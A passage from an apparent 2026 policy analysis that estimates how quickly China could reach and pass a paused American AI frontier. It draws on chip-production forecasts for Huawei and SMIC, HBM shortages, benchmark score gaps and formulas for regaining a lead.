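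A Chinese laboratory with as much compute as an American one had 11 months ago can therefore build a better model than the American laboratory could then. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of American progress comes from additional compute and the rest from better methods, which reach China immediately. The backward-looking gap in models is then

$$B=s\times\frac{\ln R}{\ln g}.$$

With $R$ at 3.5 and $g$ at 4.1, the gap is a little over five months if compute accounts for half of American progress, and eight months if it accounts for three quarters. The measured lead is similar, at six to nine months. The formula is only a rough check because it leaves out the time methods take to spread, which lengthens the lead, and distillation, which shortens it.

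### If China pooled its chips

Wang thinks the Chinese state is good at concentrating resources on very large tasks. It could combine the chips of many companies in a single AI project, as it does in an AI Futures Project scenario that begins in 2026. In that scenario, China is assumed to have 15% of the world's compute, and two thirds of that, or 10% of the world's total, goes to the national project. American compute remains divided among companies, and the leading one has 15 to 20% of the world's total. That is only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project has, so under the square-root rule the company's research would be 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

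China's share now appears to be closer to 10%. A project that pooled two thirds of that would have less than 7% of the world's compute, so the same American company would have 2.2 to 3 times as much and do research about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Pooling would also be difficult. Smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, rented ones are in other countries, and companies such as Alibaba would have to take chips away from their customers. DeepSeek and Moonshot still released competing models in 2026, so there is little outward sign that such pooling has begun.

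Parrack argues that if China put half of its compute into research, each American frontier laboratory could match it with a small fraction of the laboratory's own compute. That seems too optimistic. If the United States has 72% of the world's compute and nine times as much as China, half of China's compute is 4% of the world total. By the AI Futures Project's figures for each laboratory's share in 2025, matching that would take about a quarter of Google's compute and 40 to 80% of OpenAI's. The leading laboratories' shares have probably grown since then, which would make matching China easier.

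During an American pause, pooling chips would matter mainly because it could speed up China's progress. If the leading American developer has 15% of the world's compute, and 3.5 times as much as its Chinese competitor, the competitor has a little over 4%. A Chinese national project with 7 to 10% would have about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much compute as that competitor, so its research would be 1.25 to 1.5 times as fast under the square-root rule. If China's models improved faster by the same factor, a forward-looking gap of six months would shrink to four or five. The United States could pool its own chips in response, but it couldn't use them to build more capable models until the pause ended.

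## How many AI chips Huawei and SMIC could add during a pause

Pooling only brings together chips China already has, so to add more during a pause, China would have to import or make them. Huawei, the telecom and smartphone company, accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power China makes, and SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures Huawei's newest processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The 2026 chips equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power, less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship that year.

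### Printing the processors

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. Logic dies do the calculations, and stacks of memory beside them supply the data. Huawei designs the logic dies, SMIC makes them on silicon wafers, and packaging companies join them to memory from other suppliers. A shortage at any of these steps limits the number of finished chips.

The best chip factories print transistors with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML sells and which China can't legally buy. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose longer-wavelength light can't directly print lines as fine as EUV can. SMIC instead prints guide lines 128 nanometers apart, coats their sides and removes the guides, so the coatings remain as twice as many lines. Doing this twice gives lines 32 nanometers apart. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal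 Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, worked out this method by cutting open a Huawei phone processor.

SMIC's newest process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, slightly more than TSMC's older N6 process. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about twice as many. SMIC also pays more to reach its density because it needs extra manufacturing steps, each of which costs money and has to line up with the previous ones.

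The share of dies on a wafer that work is the yield. If defects fall evenly, with $\delta$ per square millimeter, the yield of a die with area $a$ is

$$Y=e^{-\delta a}.$$

In one example, Epoch assumes that 70% of phone processor dies measuring 137 square millimeters work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work. The low yield of large dies is probably why Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, is weaker than the Ascend 910C of 2025. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while those of the 950 are about 400 each. At the defect density in Epoch's example, 18% of the larger dies and 35% of the smaller ones would work. A wafer of 950s would then supply more than three times as many chips as a wafer of 910Cs, and about twice the total computing power.

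Analysts disagree about how much SMIC limits Huawei's chip production. In March 2026, TechInsights predicted in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* that N+3 yields would be too low for data center chips, whereas Epoch expects Huawei to use N+3 for both the 950 and its successor. Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity also differ. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put it at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027.

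TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites sources who put China's output below 20,000 wafers in February, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. The bank UBS, as quoted by Improve the News, had heard of a target of 150,000 to 160,000 a month by the end of 2027. These targets are weak evidence of what the factories will achieve. But Patel and colleagues calculated that even a single-digit percentage of SMIC's capacity would be enough for more than a million Ascend dies, so they looked for a bottleneck other than SMIC's capacity.

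### The memory shortage

They found it in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. Ordinary memory is much slower than HBM, and a chip's logic sits idle when data arrives too slowly. The leading suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and export controls have barred them from selling advanced HBM to China since the end of 2024.

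Huawei relied largely on foreign parts in 2025. It had obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. Chinese companies had also bought 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. Epoch expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026.

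CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is supposed to fill the gap. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends. Epoch's estimate for 2026 is similar:

| Huawei chip | Source of its memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
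| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only one chip in six therefore uses Chinese HBM, and even that share may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. Huawei sells chips with HBM under its own brand but doesn't name the manufacturer.

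Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data center in Inner Mongolia, which is half of Epoch's estimate for all 950DTs in 2026.

### Many weak chips in one system

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system joins 72 in one rack. The next version, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will join 8,192. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can communicate with all the others at full speed, but in a SuperPoD, data for distant chips passes through shared connections that can become congested. Performance therefore depends on software that keeps related work on neighboring chips.

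Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the two companies couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones to run the finished models. New Ascend chips therefore help research mainly by freeing Nvidia chips that would otherwise serve customers.

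Large systems don't relieve the shortage either. All the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would fill only about 180 SuperPoDs. In September, Huawei said that its next SuperPoD would join 4,096 chips instead of the planned 15,488. An expert quoted in a Taiwanese report, 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市*, attributes the cut to limited production capacity and HBM. At the same event, Huawei brought forward the Ascend 960DT, meant for training, by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027 according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Huawei still admitted that supply can't keep up, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

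### Where the 4 percent comes from

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) says that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The measure is total processing performance, a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The figures match those Chris McGuire published for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in December 2025.

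These figures come from the higher of McGuire's two cases, which McGuire regarded as very aggressive and intended to be generous to Huawei. Anthropic presented them as a plain forecast. In this case, Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, twice as many as in the median case, while Nvidia makes 6.75 million and about 10 million. In the median case, Huawei's share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

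| Forecast | Year | Huawei chips | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR, median case | 2026 | 1 million | Under 3% |
| CFR, median case | 2027 | 2 million | 1% |
| CFR, aggressive case | 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| CFR, aggressive case | 2027 | 4 million | 2% |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 2026 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 240,000 | About 0.5% |
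| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | – | About 1% |
| Patel and colleagues, no HBM shortage | 2026 | Over 5 million | About 17% |

Epoch's newer estimate supports the 4% for 2026, though its chip totals are lower for both companies, at 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's share reaches 6% at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. The 17% figure combines a hypothetical number of 910Cs from Patel and colleagues with Epoch's figure for Nvidia. It indicates the share Huawei might reach with SMIC's production if it could buy all the HBM it wanted.

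Counts of chips make the Chinese industry look much stronger than it is, because they treat weak and powerful chips alike. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*.

Some American claims err in the other direction, overstating the American lead. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of Anthropic that American-designed chips probably outnumbered Chinese ones "by two orders of magnitude", or about a hundredfold. Nvidia's 4.5 million chips that year were only about 22 times the Commerce Department's low estimate of 200,000 for China, and less than six times Epoch's estimate for Huawei alone.

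### More chips, a smaller share

In 2026 Huawei makes about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, and they are on average about a seventh as powerful, so Huawei's chips add up to roughly a twenty-fifth of the computing power of Nvidia's.

In McGuire's aggressive case, Huawei doubles its chip output in 2027, but its total computing power grows only about 50% because the weaker 950 replaces the 910C. Nvidia's total has to triple for Huawei's share to halve. Nvidia can do that by making 50% more chips and doubling their average computing power.

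Huawei's share also falls because the stockpile of foreign HBM runs out. It drops from under 4% in 2026 to about 1% in 2028, even though CXMT makes far more memory by then. The share that Chinese HBM alone supports doubles over the same period, from 0.5% to about 1%. In Epoch's model, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM shrinks from 73-fold to 11-fold over those years, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7-fold to ninefold.

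A fall in China's share matters less during a pause than in an open race, because the computing power needed to match a frozen frontier doesn't rise when Nvidia ships more chips. Catching up depends on how much China adds to its own supply.

### When China could make leading chips unaided

The longer a pause lasts, the more Huawei and SMIC's AI chip production depends on whether China can build its own chipmaking machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls lithography the most stubborn bottleneck. China's main maker of lithography machines has only 4% of the world market even for those that print older types of chip. SMIC began testing a Chinese deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machine in September 2025, according to the German research institute MERICS.

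China has also assembled a prototype EUV machine, partly from components of older ASML machines. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025), the government wants working chips from it by 2028, but sources consider 2030 more realistic.

Mass production can begin many years after the first working chips. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* notes that ASML had what could be called pre-commercial EUV machines in 2006, but commercial production with them began only in 2019. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has predicted that China will have pre-commercial EUV machines, and fully domestic DUV ones, by 2030. If China then took half as long as ASML did, mass production would start around 2036 or 2037. ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind,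 which points to a date between 2034 and 2039.

The AI Futures Project thinks China may make significant amounts of homegrown chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of US export controls stays mediocre. It thinks robust enforcement that also covered key equipment and components could delay China's independence in chips until the late 2030s.

Huawei hopes to get around the problem by stacking logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. By 2031 it wants to fit as many transistors into a given area as a much more advanced process would. The first Ascend chip with stacked logic is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia's first. Stacking also makes low yields worse, because every layer has to work. In Epoch's example, half of two-layer stacks made from phone dies would work, but only about 1% of those made from 800-square-millimeter dies.

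### Six months, two years and five years

If China could use about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, it had the equivalent of 2.2 million H100s. Chinese production in 2026 adds about 1.1 million, of which Huawei accounts for 880,000, or about 80%. As a rough estimate, that brings the total to 3.3 million by the end of 2026, excluding any foreign chips obtained that year.

For the first two years, the low case assumes that Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. Epoch's figures then imply roughly 0.4 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and 1 million in 2028. The high case uses McGuire's figure of 4 million Ascend 950s a year, or about 2 million H100-equivalents. Both cases add 25% for chips from other Chinese designers.

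The five-year figures are based on Epoch's rough scenario for 2030, in which an optimistic expansion of Chinese memory production lets Huawei make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. In the low case, Huawei makes half as many, which is about what CXMT could support without other memory makers if its HBM output grows tenfold as expected. Both cases start from Epoch's figures for 2027 and 2028, with steady growth to 2030 and the same output in 2031 as in 2030.

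| Pause beginning in January 2027 | Chinese-made compute added (H100-equivalents) | Compared with 3.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.25–1.25 million | 8–38% more |
| Two years | 1.75–5 million | 50–150% more |
| Five years | 24–44 million | 7–13 times as much again |

A six-month pause would be too short for Chinese factories to respond. Epoch allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing a chip, so nearly all the chips China completed during the pause would come from wafers it had already started or planned. Under the square-root rule, the extra compute would make research 4 to 17% faster by the end of the pause. Even in the high case, compute would grow less than twofold a year, while the world's AI capacity has been growing 2.5- to 3.3-fold. If China's share of that capacity has stayed anywhere near 10%, its laboratories have had faster growth in compute than Chinese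 chipmakers can supply. Domestic production alone would be unlikely to speed them up.

In two years, CXMT could convert more of its factories to HBM, and SMIC could improve its yields. The low case probably leaves out some production, because Huawei could keep making chips that use ordinary memory, such as the 950PR. The high case would need much more HBM than Epoch expects China to make. In both cases, the chips would still come from DUV machines, because no one forecasts that China will mass-produce chips with EUV by the end of 2028.

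By the end of a five-year pause, China's compute would be many times larger than at the start. This growth wouldn't require EUV, because the memory expansion in Epoch's scenario works with the processes SMIC already has or is developing. How China compared with the United States would depend on whether American companies kept installing chips. They will probably have at least 30 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If the pause stopped them from installing more, China could match that total around 2031 or 2032. If they continued, Nvidia's output at its expected 2028 level would still be about seven times Huawei's in 2030.

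A five-year pause starting in 2027 would end in the early 2030s, when the AI Futures Project thinks China might produce significant numbers of chips independently if enforcement stays weak. If controls on machines and components were strict, a pause would have to last close to a decade before China could make leading chips on its own.

### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

Some critics argue that the controls will bring that date forward, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei. Nvidia claimed 95% of the Chinese market before the sanctions and had 55% in 2025, and its chief executive has since put its share at zero. Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware. These customers also find faults in Huawei's software, which helps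 the company improve it. Manufacturing knowledge is spreading within China too. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its advanced processes to another chipmaker, Hua Hong, on the government's instructions.

Anthropic replies that China's drive for self-sufficiency began years before the controls, with programs such as Made in China 2025, and that its chipmakers remain far behind despite the funding. This shows that China would have tried without the controls, but they may still have made it try harder. In July, McGuire argued in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that China was becoming more reliant on American technology. One of his examples was the White House's claim that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

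The critics' argument applies best to controls on finished chips, which give Huawei customers. Controls on memory and lithography machines limit how many chips Huawei can make for them. At present the limits on production matter more, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill and new customers don't increase its supply of HBM. Chinese negotiators seem to agree. According to Patel and colleagues, they asked Washington during trade talks in 2025 to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

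For a pause of six months or two years, controls on equipment and memory almost certainly reduce the number of chips China can add. Over five years or more, critics of the controls have a better case, because revenue from a protected home market can pay for new machines and factories. China's progress on chipmaking machines has been slow so far. Tom's Hardware reported that in March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other Chinese semiconductor companies called China's toolmaking industry "small, fragmented, and weak". The government is now redirecting a $47.5 billion state fund toward lithography and chip design software.

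## How soon China would reach and pass a frozen frontier

In the first year of a pause, Chinese chip factories could not add enough computing power to change the pace of Chinese research much, so a first estimate of how soon China would catch up can assume that its models keep improving at their recent speed.

### Twelve points in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch's index, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, and Epoch reported a score of 174 in its newsletter two days later. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it the following week. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores about 162. The gap is therefore about 12 points, up from 5.2 points when Kimi K3 appeared in July.

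Epoch AI's intervals for models near 162 suggest that each of the two scores could be off by 3 points. If the errors are independent, the true gap is probably between 8 and 16 points. Fable 5.2 also scored about 6 points above the trend line that Epoch fitted in September, at the edge of the 90% range for a new record. A score that high could be partly luck, but a second company's model reached nearly the same level within days.

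The gap also depends on the day the pause begins. On November 8 the best public score was still GPT-6 Astra's 169, 7 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. At 14 points a year, China would close that gap in six months. But Fable 5.2 already existed on November 8. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its engineers had used the model for large software migrations before the release. A pause that began that day would therefore have frozen the frontier at 174 or higher. China would need a little over ten months to close the 12 points between Kimi K3.1 Pro and 174.

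### The speed of Chinese progress

Starting from Kimi K3.1 Pro's own score avoids the main mistake of the July forecast for Mythos Preview, but the result still depends on the assumed speed.

| How the Chinese speed is measured | Points a year | Months to gain 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| Line through 12 national records, January 2025 to July 2026 | 10.7 | 13.5 |
| The same line with Kimi K3.1 Pro added | 12.1 | 11.9 |
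| Moonshot's models alone, up to July 2026 | 13.8 | 10.4 |
| Z.ai's models alone, up to July 2026 | 16.2 | 8.9 |
| Rise in the national record, October 2025 to October 2026 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro | 17.2 | 8.4 |
| The same, with Kimi K3's preliminary score | 23.9 | 6.0 |

The figures for Moonshot and Z.ai come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and the others from Epoch's scores.

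The rate of 24 points a year in the last row is too high because it uses Kimi K3's preliminary score of 155.5, which Epoch has since raised to 157.3. The revision reduces the gain from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 162, from 6.5 points to 4.7.

Even the corrected figure of 17 points a year would be weak evidence if it rested on those two models alone. Their scores are 4.7 points apart, and the error in that difference could be nearly 4 points in either direction. The speed could then be anything from 3 to 32 points a year, and the time to catch up anything from four and a half months to four years. The true range is somewhat narrower, because both models took many of the same tests and some of the errors cancel out. The speed also depends on the period measured. The figure of 17 uses the 99 days between the two releases. No stronger Chinese model seems to have followed by early December,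 and measuring until then gives only 12 points a year.

The rise over a full year is more convincing. On October 23, 2025, the Chinese record was 145.0, held by a DeepSeek model, and exactly a year later Kimi K3.1 Pro raised it to 162. That 17-point rise came from nine new records by four companies. A year that ends on the day of a big release still overstates the speed, so 17 points a year is better treated as the upper end of the likely range. The lower end is 12, from the line that includes Kimi K3.1 Pro. A speed of 14 points a year lies between them and matches the long-run speed of the American frontier.

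At these speeds, China would match Fable 5.2 between 8.5 and 12 months after a pause began. If the pause started in early December 2026, China would catch up between late August and early December 2027, with a middle estimate of mid-October.

### Who leads when the pause ends

If American progress stops, China catches up after $T=D/c$. When a pause of length $P$ ends, China still needs $T-P$ to reach the American level. A negative value means China passed that level that long ago. The next table shows who leads and by how many months. Its last column keeps 24 points a year as a fast case, since China could reach that speed if it pooled its chips.

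| Length of pause | 12 points a year | 14 points a year | 17 points a year | 24 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | US by 9 | US by 7.3 | US by 5.5 | US by 3 |
| 6 months | US by 6 | US by 4.3 | US by 2.5 | Level |
| 12 months | Level | China by 1.7 | China by 3.5 | China by 6 |
| 24 months | China by 12 | China by 13.7 | China by 15.5 | China by 18 |

A three-month pause leaves the United States ahead at every speed, and a two-year pause leaves China at least a year ahead. Abu Baker argued in November that the United States could slow down for about a month without risking its lead, but on these figures it could stop completely for much longer. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risks very small, which is far longer than any figure in the table.

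The public scores leave out unreleased American models, which may add up to three months to the lead. They also leave out the progress Chinese laboratories have presumably made in the six weeks since Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Subtracting those six weeks leaves the United States with a net gain of about a month and a half at most. With that gain, the two countries would be almost exactly level after a 12-month pause if China improved by 14 points a year, and China would be two months ahead if it improved by 17.

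China's top score also rises in jumps, as new models are released. If it rises 14 points a year and records come about three months apart, as Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro did, each record is about 3.5 points above the last. The first Chinese model to reach 174 could therefore arrive a few weeks before or after the calculated date, and it could beat Fable 5.2 by a few points on release. A difference of one or two months in the table is too small to show who would be ahead.

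### Winning the lead back

If China is ahead when the pause ends, the American companies have to improve faster than the Chinese ones to catch up. Let $m$ be China's lead in months and $k$ the number of times faster that American models improve once work resumes. China's lead is $cm$ points, and it shrinks by $kc-c$ points per unit of time, so the recovery takes

$$R=\frac{cm}{kc-c}=\frac{m}{k-1}$$

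months. China's speed cancels out. With Parrack's estimate of 1.9 for the research speed of a leading American company relative to a Chinese one, the United States regains 0.9 months of lead per month, and a two-month deficit takes a little over two months to erase.

| China's lead at the end of the pause | Recovery if the US is 1.3 times as fast | Recovery if the US is 1.9 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
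| 1.7 months (12-month pause, 14 points a year) | 6 months | 2 months |
| 3.5 months (12-month pause, 17 points a year) | 12 months | 4 months |
| 13.7 months (24-month pause, 14 points a year) | 46 months | 15 months |

These are the times needed to draw level. Regaining the whole original lead takes longer, because a pause of $P$ months reduces the lead by $P$ months of Chinese progress, whether or not China pulls ahead. After a one-year pause, the United States would need 13 months to restore its former lead if it progressed at 1.9 times China's speed, and more than three years at 1.3 times.

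The right value of $k$ is hard to estimate from past scores. In the year to October 23, 2026, the American record rose only 1.1 times as much as the Chinese one. In the year to November 9, which includes Fable 5.2, it rose 1.5 times as much. The middle column of the earlier table is based on China improving as fast as the United States has over the long run. If the two countries kept improving at the same rate after the pause, the Americans would never catch up. There is reason to expect the Americans to do better than that, because part of the Chinese companies' speed has come from following others and copying what already works. American companies would get that advantage once they were behind. They could study the leading Chinese model and, if its developer published the weights as Moonshot has done before, run it on their own chips.

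Parrack's figure is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes both laboratories have equally capable AI. After a long pause, American researchers would be working with weaker models than their Chinese rivals. If better AI made Chinese research 25 percent faster, the American advantage would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5, and recovering from a two-month deficit would take nearly four months. The formula also assumes that progress resumes at full speed on the first day. A company that has trained nothing new for a year needs months to train and test its next large model. By then some of its researchers may have left, and investors who expected rapid growth may have moved their money elsewhere. A pause with a known end date would do less of this damage than an open-ended one, because companies could plan for the restart.

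In other respects, 1.9 may be too low. It assumes that an American company has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that ratio would rise if American data centers kept growing during the pause. If American compute grew 2.5-fold during a one-year pause and Chinese compute grew 1.5-fold, the ratio would reach 5.8. Under the square-root rule, American research would then be 2.4 times as fast as Chinese research and would erase a two-month deficit in less than a month and a half. Researchers might also return with untested ideas, especially if the rules had allowed small experiments, so some of the first improvements after a pause could come unusually fast.

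The people who write the rules for a pause can partly decide whether data centers keep growing. But companies build them largely because they expect to sell better models, and a pause removes that expectation while it lasts. Construction would be more likely to continue if companies could still earn enough from existing models to justify it.

### Why a month of lead is worth more than it was

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR examined internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

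At the long-run speed of 14 points a year, American models gain 1.2 points a month on Epoch's index. At the new speed, which is twice as fast, they gain 2.3. A seven-month American lead is therefore 8 points if built at the old speed and 16 if built at the new one. At 14 points a year, China would need seven months to close the first gap and 14 months to close the second, so a pause could last twice as long before China caught up.

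METR measured one company on tasks where success is easy to define, so its estimate can't be applied directly to a general index. The index does point in the same direction. The American record rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, or about 27 points a year. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* found that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, or 18 without the estimated score for Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was gaining 14. The period from June to November is short and ends on the day of a very strong release, so 27 probably overstates the lasting speed. Still, the faster American progress explains how the gap could more than double between July and November while China was also speeding up.

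The part of the lead that comes from unreleased models would also grow. American companies would gain 8 points instead of 4 during a release delay of three and a half months. The allowance for unreleased models could then need to be up to six months instead of three.

The faster AI progresses, the more of a lead a pause would give up. The American companies would have lost about 7 points in a six-month pause that began in 2025. At the speed of the past few months, they would lose about 14, more than their entire present lead. China wouldn't reach 174 any sooner as a result, but whether the American companies could rebuild the lost lead as quickly would depend on whether they were still the only ones with help from AI.

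### If Chinese research speeds up

Chinese models have been catching up even without a pause. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. If the lag shrank by two to three months over about a year, Chinese models made 14 or 15 months' worth of American progress in 12 months.

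Pooling chips in a national project could make Chinese research 1.25 to 1.5 times as fast. At a starting speed of 14 points a year, China would then match Fable 5.2 after seven to eight months instead of ten. At a starting speed of 17 points a year, it would take six to seven months. The government would need time to collect the chips and get them working together, so a pause of a few months would probably be over before pooling had much effect. An announced pause of a year or two would give the government a reason to pool chips and enough time to do it.

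Automated research is a greater uncertainty because it could raise the speed of progress repeatedly. Leaders of Chinese laboratories now openly discuss recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". These ambitions don't show that the models are ready. Hong tested six models, including the top two on the index, on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

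But AI can speed up research long before it replaces researchers. Amodei dated the acceleration in American laboratories to about the summer of 2026. The best public model early that summer, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is now at about the same level. If models at that level caused the acceleration, Chinese laboratories could be starting to get the same help now. They have less compute to run AI researchers and test ideas, so the effect should be smaller. In the extreme case, Chinese progress would double at once from 14 to 28 points a year, and China would match the frozen frontier in five months.

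A gradual acceleration is more plausible, and METR's estimate gives a rough rate for it. The middle of METR's earlier period falls around the end of 2024, when the American record was about 143. By October 2026 the best American models, including unreleased ones, were at 169 to 174. Research speed therefore doubled while capability rose by roughly 30 points. If better AI caused the whole doubling, research speed doubles with every 30 points of capability. If AI caused only half of it, as Tadepalli's argument suggests, each doubling takes 60 points or more. METR's own view is closer to the 30-point figure.

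Let $h$ be this number of points. A country that now gains $c$ points a year, and speeds up as its models improve, gains another $x$ points in

$$t=\frac{h}{c\ln 2}\left(1-2^{-x/h}\right)$$

years. The effect on the date of catching up is modest. At a starting speed of 14 points a year, China would gain its 12 points in 9 months if $h$ is 30 and in 9.6 months if $h$ is 60, compared with 10.3 months at constant speed. The effect on long pauses is far greater.

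| China's lead over the frozen frontier, in points | Constant speed | Speed doubles every 60 points | Speed doubles every 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 months | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| After 24 months | 16 | 22 | 33 |

The right-hand column is unreliable far beyond two years. With $h$ at 30, the formula gives infinite capability after about three years, which a shortage of chips would prevent. The American record also rose along a nearly straight line from late 2024 to mid-2026, even though AI was helping increasingly with the research. Further progress may get harder at about the same rate as the help improves. That would make the acceleration weaker than the formula implies for both China and the United States.

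### If Chinese research loses its model to copy

Chinese progress could also slow during a pause, because part of its speed may come from American models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to extract Claude's capabilities, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). *America First* concludes that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, the United States might be able to slow the whole world down by slowing its own public models, but it calls this speculation and says nobody has measured the strength of that dependence. Hacking tests provide some indirect evidence, because American safeguards make hacking skills difficult to distill. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that GLM-5.2 came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on the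 coding tests its developer reported, but only equaled the older Opus 4.5 in the British institute's simulated cyberattacks. Distillation would explain that pattern, but so would training aimed at popular coding tests. Even if the dependence is strong, most of the slowdown would come only after China had matched the frozen American models. If Chinese speed halved from 14 to 7 points a year once it caught up, China would be 8 points ahead after a two-year pause instead of 16.

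### When a deficit keeps growing

The recovery formula assumes that the American companies keep their speed advantage no matter how far behind they are. If AI does much of the research, this isn't guaranteed, because the country with the better models also has the better researchers. With a Chinese lead of $G$ points, an American advantage of 1.9 at equal capability becomes

$$k=1.9\times2^{-G/h}.$$

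The American companies catch up only while this is greater than 1, which requires $G < 0.93h$. If $G$ is larger, the Chinese companies are faster despite having less compute, and their lead grows.

After a one-year pause, there is little danger that the United States would keep falling behind once it resumed. If research speed doubles with every 30 points of capability, China would be 5 points ahead, and the American advantage in research speed would fall from 1.9 times to 1.7 times. A two-year pause could be more dangerous. On the same assumption, China would be 33 points ahead. A lead of 28 points would be enough to cancel the American advantage, so the United States would fall further behind after it resumed. If each doubling takes 60 points, China would be 22 points ahead after two years, short of the 56 needed to cancel the advantage, and the United States would recover.

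The limit would change if AI took over most of the research, since each improvement in the models would then matter more. If research speed came to double with every 10 points, a Chinese lead of just over 9 points would cancel the American advantage in compute. Even at a constant 14 points a year, China would have that lead after an 18-month pause, and sooner if its own research was accelerating.

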